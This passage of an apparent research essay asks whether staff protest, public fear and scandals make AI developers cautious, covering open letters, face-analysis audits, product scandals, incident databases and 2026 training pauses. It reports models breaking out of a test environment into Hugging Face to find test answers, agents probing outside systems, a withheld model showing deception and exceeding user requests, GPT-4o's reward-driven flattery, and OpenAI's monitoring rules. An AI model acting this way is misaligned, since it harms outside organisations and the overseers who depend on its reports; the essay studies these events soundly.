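Employees who object to a company's decisions can sign a petition instead of quitting. In early 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided," which urged both companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI took the Pentagon contract anyway. It later amended the contract, and its staff and the customers who were deleting ChatGPT may have influenced that decision.

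An earlier protest at Google achieved more. In 2018, after thousands of employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The promise lasted seven years, a long time for a voluntary one, but Google dropped it in 2025, just as the military was becoming a more important customer for AI.

Employees may also be losing some power as AI does more of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Such a company can more easily do without a junior programmer who quits in protest. Senior researchers may have gained power, though, because human attention has become the bottleneck. If so, the company's caution increasingly depends on the opinions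 of a few people.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest recent action by frontier developers' staff was an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, and the total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it at the start of August.

The letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier," but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The technology and rules would presumably include ways to check that rivals had slowed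 down.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

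The shares are low, but the totals include salespeople, lawyers and others who may never have seen the letter. Senior people signed more often. Senior signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its head of safety Saachi Jain, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. No staff from SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed.

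The letter's mild wording divided people who wanted developers to slow down. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling." He thinks readers can take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean security breaches when many signers mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it let people who disagree about the size of the danger all sign. Mowshowitz probably has the better argument if the aim was to show how widespread the concern is, though such broad wording also lets any company endorse the letter safely.

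OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The signers included the chief executive of one developer and the chief scientist of another, so the letter was partly staff pressure on management and partly a request by management to the government. The signers didn't ask the companies to give up anything, so endorsing the letter wasn't caution in the strict sense.

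Six weeks later, Altman went further, telling OpenAI's employees that the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other developers. He said this at a staff meeting in the week of September 7, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui, and acknowledged that rivals might refuse. Coxon's warning had appeared earlier that week. Pachocki also backed coordinated pacing. Altman and other executives publicly called for a slowdown that weekend.

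The staff may have influenced Altman, who had at least some reason to reassure employees who had just read Coxon's post. But he had discussed pacing with White House officials earlier in the summer. OpenAI also had less to give up by slowing down because it was short of computing power. That week it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

### Where the staff's worry comes from

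Employees of frontier developers may worry because of what they see in the models, with little influence from public opinion. The events of July fit this explanation. On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). By contrast, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had barely changed in three years.

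The breach can't be the only reason for the letter, because organizing over 1,100 signers from competing companies probably takes more than a week. Employees already had other reasons to worry about the models. In June, Anthropic published research showing that Claude wrote most of the code added to its own software, and warned that the world lacked the tools to control the pace if this kept accelerating.

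The letter's subject is even stronger evidence. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on the American public, those about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk came last. Employees who were passing on the public's fears would presumably have written about unemployment or teenagers, but they wrote about automated AI research, a danger that few people outside the industry think about.

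Mowshowitz quotes eight signers' explanations, and none of them gives public worry as a reason. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find ways to improve training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried that safety work would fall behind as new models arrived every few weeks. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI employee, mentioned the public only to argue that it needs more information to make democratic decisions about AI. These statements fit the other evidence, but they are a small sample chosen by one commentator, and people may not notice everything that influences them.

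The company people work for may also affect how cautious they are, apart from public opinion and the models themselves. Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's, although all the companies face the same public and their models are broadly similar. Part of the reason may be that signing is easy when the chief executive has already signed. Another part is probably that many of Anthropic's early employees came from organizations and movements concerned with AI safety, so they were worried before they arrived. Amodei's views also reach the whole staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, according to a Washington Post report described in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

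Public fear therefore seems to explain little of what employees worry about. It may have more effect on whether they act on those worries, because a public warning is more useful when people want to hear it, and a request to the government has a better chance when voters in both parties think AI is moving too fast.

### When the public is hostile

Public fear can also turn into hostility, which might make employees defensive. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how people in the AI world quickly condemned the attack while many strangers on social media celebrated it. Threats continued, and by July the Wall Street Journal had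 published an article about them, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Living in Fear* (2026).

Employees might naturally respond by uniting to defend the company. If strangers cheer an attack on the chief executive, a researcher who criticizes the company may look disloyal, and executives may start treating critics as a security problem. The suspect had also written about existential risk, which could make it awkward for employees to raise the subject at work.

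Some builders dismissed outside alarm even before the attack. In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. Amodei thought they had called for extreme measures without enough evidence and had made a backlash inevitable. The essay also warned at length about AI's dangers, so Amodei was rejecting alarm that seemed quasi-religious rather than denying the risk. The industry researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much may have been similarly defensive. They may also just have had more confidence in the technology, which would help explain why they chose to work for companies.

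Hostility doesn't seem to have silenced many people. Less than four months after the attack, more than a thousand employees signed a public letter about losing control of AI. Altman, whose house had been the target, said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." But people who had become more defensive would be less likely to sign, so the signatures can't show how many there were. To find out, someone would have had to survey the same employees before and after the attack.

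Hostility may also matter less when critics and employees fear the same thing. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems with little human involvement. Hundreds of Anthropic's employees had signed a letter about nearly the same danger, and Coxon, who had worked for the company until September, spoke at the protest.

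## What developers repair after a scandal

Developers often change a product after a scandal, whatever their employees think of the danger. To learn whether the publicity caused the change, a researcher would ideally compare companies that got bad press for a fault in their products with companies whose products had the same fault but got no bad press. A 2018 test of face analysis software came close to this comparison.

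### The face analysis audits

*Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave a good mix of skin tones. All three products were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results, then published the study in February 2018 and named the companies in it.

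For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs that August. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
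| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and each improved most on the group its product had served worst. IBM's new version was still not much better than Kairos's on darker-skinned women, so the contrast between named and unnamed companies depends heavily on Microsoft and Megvii.

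The comparison's main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may also have been improving, from an even worse start. The study also covered only five companies, and software companies release new versions all the time, with or without an audit. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the study doesn't prove that the first audit caused the fixes. But in a blog post mentioned in the commentary, Microsoft described changing its training data and testing so that its product would work equally well across skin tones and genders. The audit had exposed that same fault, and it's unlikely that all three companies independently chose that year to fix it.

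Amazon's response strengthens the case, because the company improved its product once newspapers had named it. Amazon publicly disputed the second audit's results, but *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, reports that the company released an updated version after the results came out.

*Saving Face* also found a limit to these repairs. Amazon's and Microsoft's products analyze faces in several ways, and both had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task earlier audits had publicized. Companies may therefore fix only what an auditor has tested. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) fits this explanation. It tested a different task, recognizing whose face is in a photograph. Amazon and Face++ were more than 97% accurate, but Microsoft, the best performer in the 2018 re-test, was 93% accurate at checking whether two photographs showed the same person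 and 83% accurate at picking out the right person, and it did better with men.

Amazon's improvement seems to have lasted, though *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found a new gap that no famous audit had tested for. Amazon's product was the most reliable of three at guessing gender. It was correct for 100% of the women the researchers classed as attractive but 89% of those they classed as unattractive, and it was less accurate still for Asian women in the second group.

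Public anger eventually led developers to restrict or withdraw products rather than repair them. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police forces. Two years later Microsoft began withdrawing the feature that guesses gender altogether. The protesters objected to the police having face recognition at all, so the improvements in accuracy that the audits had brought about did not address their complaint. Researchers have since moved on to newer products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tests image generators from Google and OpenAI for gender and skin-tone bias.

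### A press release worth 210 inspections

Publicity might also influence companies that only read about a fault at another company. The best evidence for this comes from workplace safety in the United States, where inspectors visit less than 1% of workplaces in a year.

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, standardized its rule for press releases. Regional offices would send one to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The southeastern office already used a similar cutoff. In April 2009 it publicized violations at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, including a lack of standard guardrails, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

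OSHA didn't announce the penalty cutoff for its press releases, which made the cutoff useful for research. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first gets a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces nearby. If they improved more after a penalty just above the cutoff than after one just below it, the press release was the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

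After a press release about one workplace, others in the same sector within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations, or about 1.7 fewer each. They also had fewer serious accidents, so the improvement went beyond paperwork. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, an inspection typically reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Publicity about a neighbor apparently had a larger effect on employers than an inspection of their own workplace would have had.

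Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release. That number deserves less trust than the 73% drop because it depends heavily on the method of calculation. An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), reported the same drop but put the equivalent at 40 or more inspections.

The improvement occurred only where labor unions were strong. Johnson argues that workers who read about a dangerous plant can demand changes at their own plant or higher pay for the risk, but employers only have to listen if the workers have bargaining power.

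The press releases and the face audits each reported an independently verified fault at a named company, which general worry about AI does not do. Microsoft knew which faces its product got wrong and how often, and an employer near Gainesville could check its building for missing guardrails. Neither case depended on public fear, since few people were probably worried about poultry plants in 2009.

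OSHA's press releases led neighboring companies to improve even though the releases hadn't named them, but Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, still had high error rates six months after it. The neighbors knew that the same inspectors could visit them and apply the same rules. No inspector could fine Amazon for mislabeling women, so Amazon may have thought it was unlikely to be caught until somebody tested its product. If that is the reason, an AI scandal at one company won't make its rivals much more careful unless they also expect to be tested.

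### Six product scandals

Scandals over chatbots and image generators have been much more public than those over face analysis software. In the table, the delay runs from the first wide coverage to the developer's first change to the product. The dates are approximate because outrage on social media rarely has a clear starting point.

| Product and date | Fault | Days until a response | Response | Did the fault return? |
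|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft, March 2016 | Racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets | Under 1 | Microsoft took it offline | Yes, briefly: Microsoft put it back online by accident a week later, and it tweeted about taking drugs |
| Galactica, Meta, November 2022 | Convincing but false scientific text, with invented references | 2 | Meta closed the public demonstration | Not in the demonstration, which stayed closed, but later language models also invent references |
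| Bing's chatbot, Microsoft, February 2023 | Threats to users and declarations of love | 2 | Microsoft limited conversations to five turns | In part: Microsoft soon relaxed the limit, and the chatbot's successor gave some users hostile replies a year later |
| Gemini, Google, February 2024 | Historically absurd images of people, including racially diverse Nazis | 2 | Google stopped generating images of people for six months | No similar scandal over historical images |
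| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, April 2025 | Extreme flattery | 2 | OpenAI restored the previous version | The update did not return, but the restored version still flattered users |
| Grok, xAI, January 2026 | Sexualized images of real people, including children | 7 | xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then blocked some edits | Sexualized deepfakes were still on the service in June |

Five of the six developers responded within about two days, much faster than any legislature or court. They could act quickly because the fastest response was to switch something off. Tay and Galactica were experiments that earned nothing. Google gave up more with its six-month pause, because image generation was a selling point and its rivals kept theirs. The pause is probably the best example of caution in the table, apart from OpenAI's response to the flattery scandal.

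### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible business ideas and, in one case, congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

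The company then explained what had gone wrong, in more detail than developers usually give. It had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the one that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had missed the problem partly because none of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready measured flattery. Its standard evaluations looked fine, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. A few expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted these results over their concerns and released the update.

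OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behavior, including deception and unreliability, block a release even when the other numbers looked good. Outsiders could check part of this in August, when OpenAI included flattery scores in GPT-5's system card, the document that reports a model's tests and known risks. Lower scores are better, and GPT-5's main model scored about 0.05, compared with about 0.15 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured a roughly 70% drop in flattery in real conversations.

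This is a better result than most scandals produce. OpenAI made the repair after the outcry, kept the new test after news coverage ended, and released a less flattering model even though this angered some customers. But public fear had little to do with it. Most of the complaints came from users who found the flattery annoying or ridiculous, and any company that wanted to keep them would have withdrawn the update. OpenAI also made a large exception to the repair when it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers who missed it.

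OpenAI's promise about deception may be more important than its promise about flattery. Public anger over one harm might make a developer more careful about others, and here a complaint about tone led OpenAI to promise a wider rule on releases. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model that had done badly on deception tests, but no public evidence links that decision to the 2025 promise.

### Grok's sexualized images

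Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into Elon Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people whose ordinary online photographs Grok altered. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material, a figure the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

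The fault resembled a feature xAI had been selling. Its image generator had offered a "spicy" setting since August 2025, and a journalist almost immediately got it to produce topless videos of Taylor Swift, so xAI had several months' warning before the scandal.

X first blamed its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January statement from X's safety account warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. About a week after the first wide coverage, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but made the abuse a paid feature. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, then opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On January 14, X announced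 that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

The timing suggests that regulators had more influence than the public did. In response to public outrage alone, the developer gave users a warning and added a paywall. It made the larger change only when governments threatened fines or blocked the product. But the outrage probably contributed to that change too, by helping to bring regulators in so quickly.

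The repair was incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that still found explicit images on the service in June. Hosting old images doesn't show that users could still make new ones, so the block on editing may have worked better than this suggests. But a company that wanted to fix the problem could have looked for the images and deleted them.

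By the summer the dispute had moved to the courts. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the first such case and notes that xAI was also facing lawsuits that blamed the company. The same month Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

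Regulators took much longer to finish their investigations than to open them. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it. The European Commission had its own investigation, which Vergnolle considers a test of whether the European Union can enforce its existing law on online platforms. A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another rule or just better enforcement of the ones it had.

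OpenAI and xAI responded differently partly because the problems affected different people. The flattery annoyed ChatGPT's own users, who could leave. Grok gave its users what they requested, and the people in the photographs weren't customers, so they couldn't put pressure on xAI by leaving. Bad publicity about that kind of harm probably doesn't hurt a developer much unless it leads to action by a court or regulator. Lawsuits from parents similarly led chatbot companies to make changes for minors.

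### How often a reported harm leads to a change

Six famous scandals can't show what usually happens, because people remember them for being unusual. Incident databases, which are built from news reports, cover many more cases.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found little evidence of developers explaining themselves after an incident. It studied the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. The database's editors had labeled 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as official responses from the organizations responsible. Only five of those were official statements that an organization had volunteered. The others were mostly comments to journalists, or reactions from victims, legislators and other people who weren't responsible for the harm.

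Two of the five concerned Tay and Gemini, and another concerned a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. Richards and colleagues found that the organizations promised to learn from their mistakes but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. The editors began labeling responses only in 2023, so they have probably missed many from earlier years, but they are very unlikely to have missed hundreds.

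Richards and colleagues found that responses were less common when it was clear which company was to blame. Incidents in which one organization both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a labeled response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system, most of them deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Those responses came from parents, schools and lawmakers, who demanded new laws because they had no company to complain to.

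A developer's response may also depend on how powerful the victim is. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but it opened an inquiry within a month when one of its AI systems harmed an organization in 2023. Two incidents seven years apart are only weak evidence, but they fit Johnson's finding that publicity works best for people who already have bargaining power.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that counts more kinds of response, regardless of who responded. It covers 9,705 entries from three databases, using one news article for each entry. The researchers had a language model list every action taken after the incident and sort the actions into types. The model found at least one action in 6,902 articles, and the researchers could classify 6,893 of those.

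| Type of response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or commercial restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Restrictions, such as switching off a feature, withdrawing a product or pausing it in one country, are the closest of these to a repair. Across all 9,705 entries, the figures imply that roughly 14% to 18% of reported incidents led to one. The share of real incidents is slightly higher, because some of the articles did not describe an AI incident. These figures also leave out repairs such as new filters or retraining, which Popchanovska and colleagues count separately. So perhaps one reported harm in six leads to a reported restriction, and a larger share leads to some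 kind of technical change.

Popchanovska and colleagues didn't check whether anyone carried out the reported actions, and an announced commitment can count as a response. They had another language model compare a sample of the extracted statements with the original articles, and 87% were faithful. Most of the others omitted a hedge or the source of the claim. These errors matter here because they turn "the company says it has fixed the problem" into "the company has fixed the problem."

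One of their cases shows how a company can respond when a regulator makes a specific demand. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. The Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done about the problem. OpenAI maintained that it was complying with the law, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. As with the face audits, someone had identified a specific fault at a named company, but this time the company also risked losing its users in Italy.

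### What the databases miss

All three databases depend on press coverage, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. The AI Incident Database also relies almost entirely on English-language articles, many of them submitted by a handful of people. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice may never appear in it. Companies probably respond less often to harms that nobody reports, so in this respect the databases make developers look more responsive than they are.

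Other gaps in the data make developers look less responsive than they are. Developers often fix faults quietly, and journalists are much more likely to cover a lawsuit than a retrained model. Popchanovska and colleagues also used only one article for each entry, usually the first listed. A repair that came months later, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations with minors, would not be in an article about the original harm. Denial is probably more common than the table suggests, because a company that says nothing rarely makes the news.

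These errors run in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The databases also can't show how much difference publicity makes, because they contain hardly any incidents without it. Measuring that requires comparing responses to the same fault with and without press coverage, and Bing's chatbot provides a rough example. In November 2022 a user of an early version complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot was rude and misbehaving. Microsoft launched it widely in February without a strict limit on conversation length, then added a limit two days after journalists described similar behavior. Press coverage seems to have prompted a change that the complaint did not, although Microsoft may have made smaller fixes between the two, and one forum post is much weaker evidence of a fault than a week of strange transcripts.

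The databases are weakest on faults that appear before a product reaches the public. An outsider can test a face analysis product or photograph a missing guardrail, but the 2026 incidents with autonomous agents began inside developers' own systems, and journalists often learn of such incidents only if the company tells them.

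## Models held back and training paused

Developers sometimes act on a fault before a product reaches the public, by withholding a finished model or pausing training of the next one. Both usually cost more than switching off a feature, so if public fear has made any developer cautious in the strict sense, the evidence should be in decisions like these.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but withheld the full version. It said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. It instead published a version less than a tenth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

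OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell. It described the staged release as an experiment in how researchers should publish risky work. The delay didn't stop two recent graduates from making their own copy of the full-size model with about $50,000 worth of computing and publishing it in August.

Public fear of AI can't have been OpenAI's main reason for holding back GPT-2, since few people outside the field had heard of language models. But many Americans had worried about fake news since the 2016 election, and OpenAI's list of dangers reflected that worry. Google had a much bigger reputation to protect when it later delayed its chatbot, LaMDA.

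### Mythos and GPT-5.6

By 2026 the main worry behind such decisions was cyberattacks. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The company offered it only to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got a similar model.

Anthropic gave up sales by limiting the model to a few large customers, but it may not have been able to serve more. The model was expensive to run, and Anthropic charged five times the rate of its best public model. A company short of computing power would also have started with a few large customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was due to caution and how much to limited computing power. Anthropic released a safer version more widely in June, which its employee Dianne Penn called "deliberately more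 conservative," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The same month, the government asked OpenAI for a similar arrangement. On June 24 Altman told employees that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access "customer by customer." Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, and the stated concern was that people could misuse the model.

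The government's request made OpenAI put off selling GPT-5.6 to most of its customers. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had ever deployed broadly. Most customers therefore waited about ten weeks at most for a model as capable as GPT-5.6.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot limited a model's abilities instead of delaying its release. To make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to criminals, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. It released the model on October 23, 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the scores on a hacking test.

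| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the model's improvement in hacking over its predecessor, so the released version is still much better at it. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the model's standing. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3 it ranked first among models with downloadable weights on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

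Moonshot published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on November 4. After that, it could no longer monitor users or cut them off, so changing the training data was one of its few remaining safeguards. This safeguard is only partial, because a skilled user can train the missing knowledge back in.

Public fear is an unlikely reason, since the Ipsos poll found people in China relatively relaxed about AI. Moonshot may have been thinking of foreign customers or its own government, or it may not have wanted to help criminals. There is no public evidence for one of these explanations over the others.

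### OpenAI from July to November 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers went beyond their instructions and entered, or tried to enter, other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI responded with the longest series of pauses that any frontier developer has made public.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then allowed some work to resume case by case | The Hugging Face incident |
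| August 7 | Slowed development of its next model, Astra | Internal tests could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold | Both of the above |
| About September 25 | Paused training of its latest models | A review of further incidents |
| September 28 | Canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on tests of the model's behavior |
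| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | |

The August slowdown followed a written rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that dates from 2023. The rule requires extra safeguards before work continues on a model that reaches the "critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model reaches that level for cyberattacks if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios wrote that the slowdown might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of such an ability.

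OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research and product work continued. The company also began monitoring its models' activity more widely during training and testing. If the monitoring system flags a serious violation and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

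OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Constantin calls that "a fifth of the machine," which is too high. If running those models takes 100 units of computing, monitoring takes another 20, or a sixth of the total, and it is an even smaller share of all OpenAI's computing, some of which isn't monitored. Monitoring is still a large recurring expense. Investigating the Hugging Face breach probably cost much less, at $4 million to $15 million in computing, according to experts who spoke to Fortune (2026).

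OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after slowing its development. By then the company had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. Its rules had delayed the release and led it to rely on stronger protections against misuse, but they had not stopped the model from going on sale.

The next pause came about three weeks later, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing further incidents from the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

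On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, a useful trait that becomes a problem when the model does something nobody authorized.

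OpenAI had other possible reasons to withhold the model. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, Altman had already postponed the company's share sale, and withholding the model saved scarce computing power. But Jackson thought that scrapping a model just before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers on September 29 would hurt the business.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned October release. OpenAI had said that it would build later versions on the same base model, so GPT-6.2 may be more a retrained GPT-6.1 than a replacement for it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promotes better results on demanding tasks at lower cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports complaints from early testers that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too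 soon. OpenAI replied that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements. Stopping too soon is roughly the opposite of GPT-6.1's fault, so OpenAI may have caused the problem by making the model more obedient, but this is a guess.

The caution seems to have continued past September. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

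### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic also paused some training, despite suggesting that it didn't need to. On August 14 it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it revealed that it had stopped training some models it hadn't yet released, and that the halt had lasted several weeks. It came after a pair of incidents reported in late July. The August 14 statement may have referred to different models, or to the future.

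*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look more safety-conscious while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers. This competition could make them more cautious or only make them look that way, depending on whether anyone checks. Both companies asked METR, an independent AI evaluation group, to review their incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing." Outsiders have to take a company's word that it has stopped training a model, although they can see whether it has released one.

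### Is withholding a model advertising?

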